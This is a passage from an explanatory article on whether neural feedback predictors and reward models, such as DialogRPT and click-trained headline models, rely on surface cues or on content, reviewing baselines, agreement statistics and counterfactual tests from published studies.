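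Vasselli and colleagues ran a more recent comparison using Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. DialogRPT's combined score had a τ of 0.016 with overall ratings on DailyDialog and 0.184 on Topical-Chat. Without ties, this means it agreed with the raters on about 51% and 59% of pairs. A version of GPT-4 asked to rate the replies directly had a τ of 0.562 and 0.616, which means it agreed with them on about 78% and 81% of pairs.

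They also left out the relevance and human-likeness networks and compared the three feedback scores alone with ratings of a reply's content. The τ was −0.008 on DailyDialog and 0.156 on Topical-Chat, so the two added networks don't fully explain the poor result on DailyDialog.

None of this contradicts the accuracies on Reddit. Vasselli and colleagues suggest two reasons for the poor agreement with raters: Reddit doesn't represent the full range of conversations, and votes and replies may miss qualities that raters care about, such as coherence. At least the relevance network does worse outside Reddit. Microsoft Research reports that on a test of picking out actual replies from among others, it scored 0.886 on Reddit, 0.621 on DailyDialog and 0.479 on PersonaChat.

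DialogRPT has had one apparent success outside Reddit. *The BEA 2023 Shared Task on Generating AI Teacher Responses* (Tack, 2023) describes a contest in which systems wrote a teacher's next message to a student. The winning system used GPT-3.5 to write candidate messages and DialogRPT to rank them. It ranked first in both the automatic evaluation, which included DialogRPT scores, and the human evaluation. But people evaluated only the three entries with the best automatic scores, and GPT-3.5 may have contributed more to the win than the ranking did.

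Another entry, described in *Assessing the efficacy of large language models in generating accurate teacher responses* (Hicke, Masand and colleagues, 2023), climbed five places on the leaderboard when its developers put "teacher:" in front of every message. In *Adversarial Evaluation of Dialogue System Metrics*, Vasselli and Watanabe followed this up on DailyDialog and found that 99% of replies scored at least as high with the label as without it.

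When the words of each reply were shuffled, DialogRPT scored the new version at least as high as the original 80% of the time. When the word order was reversed, it did so only 15% of the time. A pure word counter would give all three versions the same score, so both figures would be 100%. DialogRPT therefore responds to word order, though often not in a way that favours readable sentences.

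## If a neural model beats the baseline, has it learned content?

A neural model that beats the baseline hasn't necessarily learned content, because its extra accuracy could also come from surface cues that a word count can't detect. On Reddit's Width signal, the number of direct replies, DialogRPT was right on 75.2% of test pairs and the word baseline on 59.6%. We can't tell from that gap whether the network uses all of the baseline's cues or hardly any of them.

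### What two accuracies say about overlap

The two accuracies only limit how often both models are right. That can't happen more often than the weaker model is right, so the maximum is 59.6% of pairs. The two accuracies add up to 134.8%, so the models must both be right on at least 34.8%. The same reasoning gives a range for every combination:

| | Network right | Network wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
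| Baseline right | 34.8–59.6% | 0–24.8% | 59.6% |
| Baseline wrong | 15.6–40.4% | 0–24.8% | 40.4% |
| Total | 75.2% | 24.8% | 100% |

At one extreme, the network is right on every pair the baseline gets right. This could happen if it copied the baseline's pick on a random 61% of pairs and was right on all the others. At the other extreme, it is right on every pair the baseline gets wrong but wrong on many that the baseline gets right, which would be odd if it relied on the same words. If the two models' successes were independent, both would be right on 0.596 × 0.752, or 44.8%, of pairs.

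In every case, the network is right and the baseline is wrong on at least 780 of the 5,000 test pairs (15.6%). Those are the best pairs to read to find out what the network adds.

Anyone who has both models' picks can count the overlap directly. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, use Cohen's κ for this, which compares the observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance:

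κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

Two models agree on a pair when both are right or both are wrong. With these accuracies, the expected agreement is 0.596 × 0.752 + 0.404 × 0.248, or 0.548. If the models made the same pick on 70% of pairs, κ would be (0.70 − 0.548)/0.452, or about 0.34.

With these two accuracies, κ can be at most 0.65, so 0.34 is not as low as it looks on a scale that ends at 1. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) point out in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that κ can't be high when one model is much more accurate than the other. For equally accurate models, κ is the share of picks that one model would have to copy from the other if it made the rest independently. They also warn that κ is noisy. In their simulations with a true value of 0.5, the 95% interval was still about 0.2 wide at 400 trials. With 5,000 pairs, it should be nearer 0.06.

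Even a high κ doesn't prove that two models use the same cues. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of the sorting algorithms Quicksort and Mergesort, which always produce the same output by different steps. Likewise, a model that relies on "lol" and one that relies on reasons will often agree if replies with "lol" rarely give reasons. A κ near zero is more informative, because models that used the same strategy would tend to fail on the same pairs.

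### What the gap combines

DialogRPT has several advantages over the word baseline, and any of them could produce the gap. It receives the post as well as the reply, with the words in order. Gao and colleagues initialised it with a model pretrained on 147 million Reddit conversations. It also has far more capacity, with 355 million parameters, while the baseline has one per word.

The baseline also ignores the length of the reply, because it averages the word scores. Length predicts Width about as well as the words do, and a regression on both might well do better than either. Part of the network's lead may therefore come from combining these two crude cues rather than from learning content.

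With enough computing time, a developer could separate these advantages by training the network several times:

| Advantage | Comparison that isolates it |
|---|---|
| The post | The network trained with the post and without it |
| Word order | The network trained on normal replies and on replies with shuffled words |
| Pretraining | The network started from pretrained weights and from random ones |
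| Capacity | A large and a small network with the same training |

The separate gains may not add up to the whole gap. For example, access to the post may help only a network that can also use word order, because both are needed to tell whether "not the fan" answers the question. Neither advantage would then produce much gain without the other.

An easier approach is to start from the bag-of-words baseline and build a series of simple models, each adding something the previous one lacked. The gain at each step shows roughly where the neural model's extra accuracy comes from, but not whether it comes from content.

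### Adding the post without a neural network

In their 2016 study of persuasion on ChangeMyView, Tan and colleagues matched each reply that changed the poster's mind with an unsuccessful reply to the same post that used similar vocabulary. This gave them 3,456 training pairs and 807 test pairs.

Length alone was right on about 60% of pairs of opening replies, and on 66% when the comparison covered everything the two challengers wrote to the poster. The bag-of-words baseline again did about as well.

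They then added features that measure word overlap between a reply and the original post. The simplest is the number of distinct words the two share. The others divide that number by the number of distinct words in the reply, in the post, or in both together. They calculated each feature for all words, for function words such as "the" and "of", and for the remaining content words.

A model using only these features was 5 percentage points more accurate than one using length in both comparisons. When the opening replies were cut to equal length, its lead grew to 14 points. Adding features of the reply's style, or the bag of words itself, improved the result only a little.

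This model has no neural network or pretraining and doesn't use word order. So when a neural predictor that receives the post beats a word-count baseline that doesn't, some of its lead may come from something as simple as counting shared words.

Successful replies shared a smaller proportion of their content words with the post. Tan and colleagues suggest that new content words can signal new information or a new perspective, in which case low overlap would reflect content. But a writer could also lower the overlap by replacing "car" with "vehicle" throughout, which adds no argument. So a feature can depend on the post and still be a surface cue.

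### A ladder for headlines

The most detailed ladder so far comes from Jung and An, in a November 2026 preprint from their company, Sigmine. They used headline tests from Upworthy, a news site that showed different headlines for the same article to randomly chosen groups of readers. They kept only headlines that shared an image and an opening paragraph, and dropped about six months of tests with a known randomisation fault.

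Random assignment removes most of the confounders that affect Reddit data. The two headlines in a pair led to the same article and were shown to comparable readers, so a real difference in click rate must come from the wording. That difference need not come from any particular word or punctuation mark, because two headlines usually differ in many ways.

They took the most clearly separated pair from each test, which gave 4,928 training pairs and 2,892 later pairs for testing. These are the accuracies on the test pairs:

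| Model | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|
| Regression on TF-IDF word counts | 69.4% |
| Regression on sentence embeddings | 74.7% |
| Regression on a frozen 8B language model | 81.3% |
| The 8B model fine-tuned on shares of clicks | 86.5% |
| The 8B model fine-tuned on click counts | 87.4% |

A sentence embedding is a list of numbers that a pretrained network produces for a whole sentence, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. A regression on word counts has to learn separate weights for "kid" and "youngster", while a regression on embeddings can treat them almost alike. Switching from word counts to embeddings raised accuracy by 5.3 points (95% interval 3.3 to 7.3). The switch adds both word order and pretraining, so we can't tell from this result how much each contributed.

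The next model is a regression on the internal representations of Qwen3-8B, a language model whose roughly 8 billion parameters stay fixed (hence "frozen"). This gained another 6.6 points. But when Jung and An asked Qwen3-8B directly which headline it would click, its answer was right on only 53.7% of pairs. The language model therefore already contained information that predicts clicks, but click data was needed to identify which parts of that information mattered.

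Fine-tuning continues the language model's training, in this case by adjusting a small set of added weights. One fine-tuned version received up to eight competing headlines in a single prompt and learned to match each one's share of the clicks. The other scored each headline separately and learned from how many times readers saw and clicked it. The study's main planned comparison was between these two versions, and the difference of 0.9 points was within the margin of error. The accuracy of fine-tuned models therefore doesn't seem to depend on having the rival headline in the prompt.

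Model size beyond a modest level doesn't seem to be the main reason either. A fine-tuned model with 0.6 billion parameters reached 83.2%, higher than the regression on the frozen 8B model. Going from 4 to 8 billion parameters changed the accuracy of the click-count version by 0.4 points, again within the margin of error.

The amount of training data matters more. The fine-tuned models were trained on 7,537 sets of about four headlines each, while the regressions on word counts and embeddings were trained on the 4,928 pairs. When Jung and An retrained the 86.5% model on a random quarter of its sets, its accuracy fell to 77.8%. The embedding regression lost much less from the same cut and scored 73.6%, so the gap between the two shrank from about 12 points to about 4. A developer with little data could find that a neural model barely beats a simple one, then find a large gap between the same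 two kinds of model after collecting more data.

The language model's accuracy could also come from memorization. The archive is public, and Upworthy published only the winning headlines, so the model may have seen the winners during pretraining. To test this, Jung and An gave it the first half of each of 600 test headlines and had it write the rest. It reproduced only one exactly, and it recalled winners no more often than losers. Word-for-word memorization is therefore an unlikely explanation, though they note that the fine-tuned model could still be using subtler traces.

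### Does the better model stop using the cruder cue?

One might hope that a more accurate model has replaced crude cues with better ones. Question marks are a good test case because headlines with one tend to lose. Jung and An scored each test pair 1 if only headline A had a question mark, −1 if only B did, and 0 otherwise, then correlated this number with which headline won. They repeated the calculation with each model's picks in place of the winners, and did the same for digits and for length in words:

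| | Question mark | Digit | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual winners | −0.174 | 0.111 | 0.118 |
| Picks of the TF-IDF model (69.4%) | −0.142 | 0.052 | 0.084 |
| Picks of the embedding model (74.7%) | −0.161 | 0.125 | 0.150 |
| Picks of the fine-tuned model (86.5%) | −0.176 | 0.124 | 0.160 |

In 725 of the 2,892 test pairs, at least one headline has a question mark. If exactly one did in each of those pairs, a correlation of −0.174 would mean that the headline with the question mark lost about 67% of the time. The models' correlations would mean that the TF-IDF model picked the other headline about 64% of the time, and the fine-tuned model about 68%.

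The fine-tuned model is 17 points more accurate than the TF-IDF model, but its picks have at least as strong a negative correlation with question marks. That correlation is almost identical to the one in the clicks.

This surface correlation also seems to come from training on clicks. Before fine-tuning, the 8B model favoured headlines with question marks when asked which it would click, with a correlation of 0.075. Fine-tuning it to pick the winner of a pair raised its accuracy but also shifted the correlation on the same prompt to −0.165.

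Comparing these correlations across models requires some care, because a model that makes more mistakes will usually show weaker correlations. If a model's mistakes had nothing to do with question marks, its picks would have a correlation of

(2 × accuracy − 1) × actual correlation

A model that is always right reproduces the actual correlation of −0.174, and one that guesses has a correlation of zero. Scaling between these by accuracy gives a reference value of (2 × 0.694 − 1) × −0.174 = −0.068 for the TF-IDF model and (2 × 0.865 − 1) × −0.174 = −0.127 for the fine-tuned model. Both models' predictions correlate more negatively with question marks than these reference values, by about 0.07 for the TF-IDF model and 0.05 for the fine-tuned model.

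Both models' correlations could arise without either model overrating the question mark. Suppose a model had no information except question marks. Its best strategy would be to pick against the headline with a question mark every time, even though that headline loses only about 67% of the time. Its correlation would then be about −0.5. All its mistakes on those pairs would be question headlines that won, so its mistakes would depend heavily on question marks.

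The reference value assumes that mistakes don't depend on the feature, and training on clicks makes that assumption false. Jung and An acknowledge this, and for click-trained models they don't count a difference from the reference as evidence that the model departs from readers' behaviour. They use the reference mainly for models they only prompted.

The fine-tuned models use more than the question mark. Always picking the headline without a question mark would be right on about 67% of the pairs where only one headline has one. On the 725 pairs where at least one headline has a question mark, the embedding model was right on 77.9% and the small fine-tuned model on 84.0%, so both often correctly predict which question headlines will win.

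Neural models that beat the baseline may be using content, but some of their extra accuracy probably comes from better detection of surface cues. The correlation with digits is more than twice as strong for the embedding model as for the TF-IDF model, presumably because embeddings represent different numbers as similar. That may account for part of the 5.3-point gain. The fine-tuned model's picks also favour longer headlines more strongly than the actual winners do, and about twice as strongly as the TF-IDF model's picks.

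### Training without any question marks

The fine-tuned model may not be responding to the question mark itself, because headlines with question marks tend to differ in other ways. In one test pair, the winner was "She says this superhero has a mental illness and I agree." The loser was "Batman has PTSD but no one is calling him 'crazy'. What gives?" The loser has a question mark, but it also names the superhero, while readers of the winner have to click to find out who it is. The fine-tuned model picked the winner, and either difference could have been the reason.

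Jung and An tested whether a model needs training examples with question marks to judge headlines that contain them. They removed every training pair with a question mark in either headline, leaving 3,288 of the 4,928 pairs, and retrained the embedding model. On the 725 test pairs with question marks, it lost 0.6 points, with a 95% interval from a loss of 2.2 to a gain of 1.1. A fine-tuned version of the 8B model that predicts click rates showed no change, with an interval of 2.2 points either way.

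The retrained embedding model had no chance to learn that headlines with question marks lose, yet it judged them about as well as before. It must have learned something from other headlines that also applies to these. That could be content, such as how much a headline reveals, or another feature of style. Performance may still have dropped slightly, since the test could reliably detect only drops of about 2.4 points or more.

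Digits may be harder to replace. Removing headlines with digits from training lowered the embedding model's score by 2.1 points on test pairs that contain such headlines. The interval runs from 0.3 to 4.1, but the result was not significant after correcting for testing several formats.

None of this shows that the original embedding model, which was trained with question marks included, scores headlines independently of their question marks. Testing that requires changing only the question mark in a headline and checking whether the score changes.

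## When does a word count raise a false alarm, and when does it miss a surface cue?

A word count raises a false alarm when a predictive word looks like a surface cue but stands for something readers value. It misses a surface cue when the cue matters only in certain contexts and its effects cancel out on average.

The Reddit lists that Gao and colleagues published probably contain some false alarms. "Why" and the question mark have high averages for Depth, probably because they mark questions. "Url" has high averages for Width and Updown, perhaps because it often marks a useful resource. If DialogRPT gives such replies higher scores, it may be responding to content.

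### Should any single word predict the label?

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, take the strictest view of predictive words. They argue that in a test of language understanding, no single word should carry any information about the right answer, and they call a task that meets this condition a competency problem. Their example is deciding whether a movie review is positive. Most reviews containing "amazing" are positive, but the word can also follow "not" or be sarcastic, so a competent reader wouldn't decide from it alone. In their view, the correlation reflects how often people use the word in praise, and a good test would remove that correlation.

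They also model how such a correlation gets into a dataset. Suppose someone starts with equal numbers of positive and negative texts containing "amazing", but rejects a share r of the negative ones and draws replacements. Positive texts then make up 1/(2 − r) of the texts containing "amazing", or 58% if r is 0.28. Collecting more data in the same way makes the imbalance easier to detect but doesn't remove it.

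To detect it, they compare the observed share p with the share p₀ expected if the word carried no information:

z = (p − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

where n is the number of occurrences. To apply this to votes, take 400 pairs in which exactly one reply contains "why", and suppose that reply wins 232 times. Then p is 0.58, p₀ is 0.5, the square root is 0.025 and z is 3.2. If "why" were the only word tested, this would be strong evidence of an association, since chance would produce a z that high less than once in a thousand tries.

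In the example, "why" would not pass the threshold that Gardner and colleagues used on SNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs labeled by whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. They tested 28,000 words at the 1% level with a Bonferroni correction, which requires a z of about 5. To reach that, "why" would have to win 250 of its 400 pairs.

With more data, much smaller imbalances become statistically significant. A word that occurs in a million pairs needs to be on the winning side in only 50.25% of them, and Gao and colleagues had 22 million training pairs for Width alone. In SNLI, the words most strongly associated with the "neither" label were "for" and "to". A significant z therefore doesn't mean that the association is large or that the word is a surface cue.

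Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, object that removing every such correlation would also remove useful knowledge. For example, people are usually happy to receive a gift, so a reader who knows nothing else about the situation should assume they are. A model trained on data without that pattern would not have this default.

Gardner and colleagues accept that a system built only to classify reviews accurately should use the word "amazing". A feedback predictor has a similar job. Votes and replies are people's reactions, and nothing about language requires questions and statements to get equal numbers of them. The z-test is still a reasonable way to find words associated with votes, but the assumption that every such association is spurious doesn't apply to feedback prediction.

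### Would the feedback change if the word did?

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, distinguishes whether a word is informative, meaning that its presence helps predict the label, from whether changing the word would change the label. A word list tends not to separate them. He uses a toy grammar for restaurant reviews to show that either can be true without the other.

Suppose every review names a food and then gives an opinion, as in "the pizza was delicious" or "the sushi was disappointing". If reviewers happen to like pizza more than sushi, 58% of the pizza reviews might be positive. The word "pizza" is then informative, with the same 0.58 as "why" above. But replacing "pizza" with "sushi" in "the pizza was delicious" leaves the review just as positive.

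Now suppose that "is great", "isn't disappointing", "is disappointing" and "isn't great" are equally common. "Isn't" and "great" each occur in one positive phrase and one negative one, so neither word is informative by itself. Changing "isn't great" to "is great" reverses the opinion, but the z-test would miss "isn't" while flagging "pizza".

Such perfect balance is very rare, so Eisenstein expects nearly every word in real data to correlate with the label. He concludes that deciding which correlations are spurious takes knowledge of the task.

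Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, address the second question with two probabilities. The probability of necessity is the chance that replacing the word would change the text's label. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the word to a text without that label would produce it. A director's name in a movie review is low on both, so a model should ignore it. "Not" is often necessary but rarely sufficient, so a model should use it together with the words around it.

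Researchers compared the effects of removing irrelevant and necessary features in natural language inference. The irrelevant feature was "!!", which they planted in a quarter of the examples, 90% of which had the "neither" label. The necessary feature was the overlap in words between the two sentences. They then trained models on data in which the feature no longer predicted the label, and erased information about it from the models' internal representations. Erasing "!!" made little difference to accuracy, but erasing word overlap lowered it sharply on the examples most affected. Forcing a feedback predictor to ignore a predictive word could similarly reduce its accuracy if the word is part of what makes a reply useful.

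An interjection such as "lol" is usually irrelevant, like the director's name, but some replies need it for their meaning. If readers would vote the same way on "lol, check the fan" without the "lol", removing it shouldn't change the predictor's score either. But in "lol, great plan", the "lol" shows that the writer is mocking the plan, and removing it turns the reply into praise.

A greeting changes the meaning less often. "Hey" has a high average for Updown, but deleting it from a piece of advice leaves the advice the same. Readers may still give more votes to replies that sound friendly. If they do, an accurate predictor has to respond to "hey", even if the developer doesn't want a chatbot to score higher by opening every message with it. Even knowing the effect on votes, the developer has to choose between predicting votes and rewarding good answers.

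A link, like "not", can matter to what a reply says. If someone offers a free textbook and links to it, deleting the link removes much of what the reply offers, so a drop in the score is reasonable. Adding a link to "Me too!" offers nothing unless it leads somewhere useful. The word count gives "url" the same score in both replies. Because "url" is a placeholder for any address, the word count also can't distinguish a link to a textbook from a link to spam.

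The greeting and the link therefore need different tests. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) distinguishes invariance tests, which make a change that shouldn't affect the prediction, from sensitivity tests, which make the smallest change that should reverse it. Deleting "hey" is an invariance test if the developer has decided that greetings shouldn't count. Replacing a useful link with a useless one is closer to a sensitivity test.

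### Cues that work only in context

A missed cue is harder to notice than a false alarm because the cue never appears on the list. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) demonstrates this problem using models that receive only part of the input. On SNLI, a neural model that received only the hypothesis was right 70.1% of the time. The examples it got wrong do not necessarily require reasoning about both sentences.

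Feng and colleagues then gave the model one more word, the last noun of the premise. Accuracy rose to 74.6%, so the model solved 15% of the examples it had previously failed. In one of them, the hypothesis is "The young boy is crying" and the added noun is "camera". The hypothesis-only model wrongly predicted that the premise implied the hypothesis, while the model with "camera" correctly predicted a contradiction. Several training premises describe children smiling at a camera, each paired with a false hypothesis about a child crying.

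The word "camera" is somewhat useful to a person, since people tend to smile for photographs. But the model had no other information about what this boy was doing. It had learned to predict a contradiction when "camera" and "crying" appear together, a pattern the hypothesis-only model could not have learned.

They also built a dataset in which the pattern is perfect and still invisible to any model that receives one sentence. They added a code word to each sentence, so that the combination gives away the label:

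| | B in hypothesis | D in hypothesis | F in hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A in premise | implies | neither | contradicts |
| C in premise | contradicts | implies | neither |
| E in premise | neither | contradicts | implies |

Each code word occurs equally often with all three labels. A model that receives both sentences can get every answer right by memorising nine combinations of code words, without understanding either sentence. A regression on word counts from both sentences would learn nothing from the code words, because it gives each one a fixed weight regardless of which other code word appears.

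The same can happen with an ordinary word in a conversation. Suppose "thanks" goes with higher scores in turns that close an exchange and lower scores in turns that open one, with equal numbers of replies in all four groups:

| | With "thanks" | Without "thanks" |
|---|---|---|
| Closing turns | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Opening turns | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Replies with "thanks" average 0.5, and so do replies without it. The word count therefore finds no effect, and adding a separate term for closing turns doesn't help. The regression needs a term for the combination:

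score = 0.6 − 0.2 × thanks − 0.2 × closing + 0.4 × thanks × closing

This rule reproduces all four means. A neural predictor that receives the conversation could learn the same rule. Adding or removing "thanks" would then change its score by 0.2, up or down depending on the turn.

If three quarters of the replies were opening turns, replies with "thanks" would average 0.45 and replies without it 0.55. The list would then show the word as mildly harmful, without showing that it helps in closing turns. "Thanks" has a low average for Width in the Reddit data, which could hide a similar mixture.

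Splitting the data by turn and running the word count on each part would expose the pattern, but the analyst would first have to suspect that the turn matters. More generally, Feng and colleagues point out that nobody can list every shortcut a model might use.

A count of single words also misses cues that depend on how words are combined. Schwartz and Stanovsky give a training set of four phrases, in which "very good" and "not bad" are positive and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each of the four words occurs once with each label, so counting single words can't separate the labels. A model could get all four phrases right by understanding negation or by memorising the pairs. If it memorised that "very good" is positive, it would get "not very good" wrong. Counting two-word units would detect the memorised pairs but miss similar cues in longer phrases.

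A word count can miss layout cues if layout is removed before counting. Three steps for cleaning a fan contain the same words whether the writer puts them in a numbered list or a single paragraph, so a counter that ignores digits and line breaks gives both versions the same counts. Gardner and colleagues removed punctuation before counting, so their analysis would have missed the "!!" that Joshi and colleagues planted. Gao and colleagues kept punctuation marks, so the question mark appears on their list. Counting line breaks, list markers and bold type as extra features would cover the more obvious layout cues, but not their effects in particular contexts.

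### A strong baseline doesn't mean that the network ignores the post

People can also read too much into a baseline that does well, because a model trained on the full input may not rely on the same cues. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, use the analogy of teaching a person from examples that contain giveaways. Without the context, the person has to use the giveaways, but with the full examples they may still learn the task properly.

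They trained two copies of the same pretrained model on SNLI, one with both sentences and one with only the hypothesis. The full model was right on 91% of test examples and the hypothesis-only model on 70%. They then selected examples that either the hypothesis-only model or a bag-of-words model had got right, and edited each premise so that the correct label changed.

One hypothesis reads "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert." In the original premise, a girl walks an ox through a green field, which contradicts the hypothesis. In the edited premise, she sits on the ox as it carries her through the Sahara, which implies the hypothesis. A model that relied only on the hypothesis would give the same answer for both premises.

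Srikanth and Rudinger edited 300 SNLI examples, 50 for each of the six possible changes of label. For five of the six changes, the full model was right on 76% to 90% of the edited examples. When the label changed from "neither" to "implies", it was right on only 42%, not far above the 33% expected from guessing. On 300 examples from a related task, it was right about three quarters of the time. The model had therefore learned to use the context in most cases, though their statement that its accuracy was consistently above 70% is not true of the change from "neither" to "implies".

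The bag-of-words model received both sentences and was right on 16% of the edited SNLI examples. The score is low partly because of how the examples were selected. The model had got many of them right before they were edited, and the edit made its old answer wrong.

Srikanth and Rudinger describe partial-input baselines as "agnostic warning signs", which can show only that a model might be ignoring the context. A larger study by Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, covered ten datasets and found that whether a model ignores the context depends on the task and the data. It also found that GPT-3 became less responsive to changes in part of the input as it received more worked examples, even though its test accuracy improved.

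Even if a word count predicted Reddit feedback as accurately as DialogRPT, DialogRPT could still be using the post, because two different models can reach the same accuracy using different information.

### Words that stand for a topic or an audience

With observational data, a word can also raise a false alarm because it is a proxy for a message's topic or audience. Tan, Lee and Pang (2014) reduced this problem in *The effect of wording on message propagation* by comparing tweets from the same person that linked to the same URL. Since the author and topic are the same, neither can explain why one tweet got more retweets.

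They checked the design on pairs of tweets with identical wording, which should get about the same number of retweets. The counts agreed best when the author had more than 5,000 followers and the second tweet came within 12 hours of the first, so they applied both limits. They also dropped the pairs with the most similar wording and kept only those with a large difference in retweets. This left 11,404 of the 1.77 million pairs.

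A classifier trained on the 10,000 most retweeted and 10,000 least retweeted tweets, without matching authors or topics, told the two groups apart 98.8% of the time. It used the words, the time of posting and the author's follower count. On 1,770 new pairs of tweets matched by author and topic, it picked the more retweeted tweet only 55.3% of the time, and retraining it without the follower count didn't help. A classifier trained on matched pairs, using words and 39 features chosen in advance, reached 65.6% on the same 1,770 pairs. People averaged 61.3% on a separate sample.

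The word lists also differ. The unmatched classifier gave some of its highest weights to "bieber", "fans", "teen" and "houston", which probably indicate a tweet's topic and likely readers. Adding "bieber" to an unrelated tweet would do little to increase its retweets. In the matched data, the top words include "retweet", "breaking" and "official", while "thanks" and "sorry" are near the bottom. Tan and colleagues suggest that "thanks" and "sorry" often mark personal messages not meant for a wider audience. If so, deleting "thanks" from such a tweet wouldn't bring it more retweets.

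The question mark is also among the worst items for getting retweets in the matched tweets, but on Reddit it is associated with longer conversations. People may want to answer a question without sharing it, so a cue that predicts one kind of feedback may not predict another.

Two tweets matched by author and link still differ in many words at once, and so do the headlines in a randomised test. Tweets with "breaking" may do well because the word tends to appear when the news is fresh, and adding it to yesterday's story might do nothing.

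## How can one test whether the trained model itself relies on a cue?

As Elazar and colleagues point out, a baseline trained on part of the input is a different model from one trained on all of it. Testing whether the full model relies on a cue therefore means changing that model's input and checking whether its output changes.

Giving the full model only part of its usual input may not show whether it relies on the missing part. For example, if DialogRPT's score for a reply barely changes when the post is removed, the network may still use the post when it is present. Every reply in its training data came with a post, so the score without one may only reflect how the network behaves on unfamiliar input.

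### Swapping the context

Elazar and colleagues propose an alternative that keeps the input complete but replaces one part with the same part of another example, chosen at random. They applied it to MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs with the same three labels as SNLI. In one pair, the premise "The other men shuffled" implies the hypothesis "The other men were shuffled around". When the premise is replaced with "The dog barked", which neither implies nor contradicts the hypothesis, a model that uses the premise should change its answer to "neither".

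They kept the examples for which the model had first answered "implies" or "contradicts", paired each with five random premises, and counted how often the answer changed. On MNLI, where the best hypothesis-only model beat always guessing the most common label by 26 percentage points, full models changed between 47% and 82% of their answers. On SQuAD 2.0, a set of questions about short passages, a model trained on part of the input scored up to 98.5%, yet the full models changed at least 97% of their answers.

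The test depends on the swap changing the right answer. In a manual check of 50 swaps per dataset, 92% to 100% did so, except on SNLI, where only 70% did. Elazar and colleagues therefore left SNLI out. Its sentences come from image captions, and two random captions about a man often contradict each other.

A model can also pass without understanding either sentence. Random sentences share few words, so a model that only counts shared words will change its answer too. The same problem would arise if we tested DialogRPT by moving "check the fan" from a post about a slow computer to one about a fallen cake. A lower score would show that the network uses the post, but not how it uses it or whether it relies on "lol".

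### Cases where the cue points the wrong way

The easiest way to test a particular cue is to use existing examples that contain the cue but have a label that goes against it. For example, if replies with "lol" usually lose, one can check the pairs in which only the winning reply has "lol". If the network gets 45% of these wrong, but only 30% of the pairs without "lol", then something associated with "lol" is probably misleading it.

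The network may rely on a feature that occurs alongside the word rather than on the word itself. If the winning replies with "lol" are short, a network that relies on length will make the same mistakes as one that relies on "lol".

Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, use a test of this kind to screen features before running more demanding tests. They applied it to ten features of MNLI, using BERT and RoBERTa, two pretrained networks they had fine-tuned on the task. All ten features passed for both networks. When they later edited the features out of the text, they could confirm reliance on only nine for BERT and six for RoBERTa.

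### Deleting the most relevant words

Another approach is to score each word by how much it contributed to a prediction, then delete the highest-scoring words to check the scores. In *Top Comment or Flop Comment?*, Risch and Krestel (2020) did this for comments on The Guardian's website. They used only the first ten comments under each article and compared each with others in the same position, because early comments get more attention. Their neural network distinguished the top 10% of comments by upvotes from the bottom 10% with 71% accuracy, compared with 61% for a length baseline. When comments were ranked by number of replies instead, the figures were 70% and 63%.

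One study compared three ways of scoring words. Sensitivity analysis measures how fast the output changes when the numbers representing a word change slightly. Integrated gradients adds up these rates of change along a path from a blank input to the real one. Layer-wise relevance propagation divides the output among the units of each earlier layer, according to their contributions, until it reaches the words.

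Deleting the most relevant words should lower accuracy on engaging comments that the network classified correctly, where accuracy starts at 100%. For engaging comments that it missed, accuracy starts at 0% and should rise when the words that counted most against classifying them as engaging are deleted. Because accuracy can only fall from 100% or rise from 0%, the test also needs a comparison with deleting random words. Deleting the words selected by integrated gradients or relevance propagation gave nearly the same results, and both changed accuracy more than deleting words selected by sensitivity analysis or at random.

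The words most relevant to predicting upvotes included "arrogant", "fantastic" and "Brexit", while "lol" and "sigh" were at the other end of the list. The list resembles the Reddit word list, but it comes from the network's predictions, not from vote counts. It still doesn't show whether the network penalises these interjections themselves or uses them as a sign of a short comment. Risch and Krestel note that people typically express these emotions in short comments, and in the politics section the comments with the most upvotes averaged 76 words, against 44 for those with the fewest.

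Deletion also creates text unlike the training data. Removing "Brexit" from "Brexit is a disaster" leaves a broken sentence, which may itself change the prediction. Comparing with random deletion helps, but random deletion often removes a word like "the", which damages the sentence less.

### Scoring one word at a time

A reward model's vocabulary is finite, so one can score every token in it as a complete answer to a prompt. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) did this for ten open reward models with the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies contain about 128,000 tokens for models built on Meta's Llama 3 and 256,000 for models built on Google's Gemma. Sorting the tokens by score produces a word list from the reward model itself. "LOVE" (4.56) and "felicity" (4.47) were at the top of the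 list from one Gemma-based model.

Such a list can reveal preferences that don't come from the preference data. Two of the reward models had the same developer and preference data, but one started from Gemma and the other from Llama. The Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variants of "Love", and the Llama-based model to variants of "Freedom". A word count of the preference data would be identical for both models, so it couldn't have predicted this difference.

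Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested this explanation by training their own reward models from Llama and Gemma with identical data and settings. In their word rankings, the Llama models again favoured words about individual achievement, such as "success", while the Gemma models favoured words about relationships, such as "friends". With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed for about the first third of training, then stopped narrowing.

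More data reduced the difference between Llama and Gemma, and with another dataset it took roughly 100,000 pairs to remove most of it. But reward models built on Qwen, a family of models from Alibaba, still differed from both after training on that many pairs.

For DialogRPT, one could score "lol" and thousands of other words as complete replies to the same posts. Every reply would be one word long, so length alone couldn't explain a low score for "lol". But the test wouldn't show how "lol" affects the score when it begins a useful piece of advice. One-word answers also suit only some prompts, though the 2025 study found similar patterns when it searched for high-scoring answers of several tokens.

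### Changing the cue and nothing else

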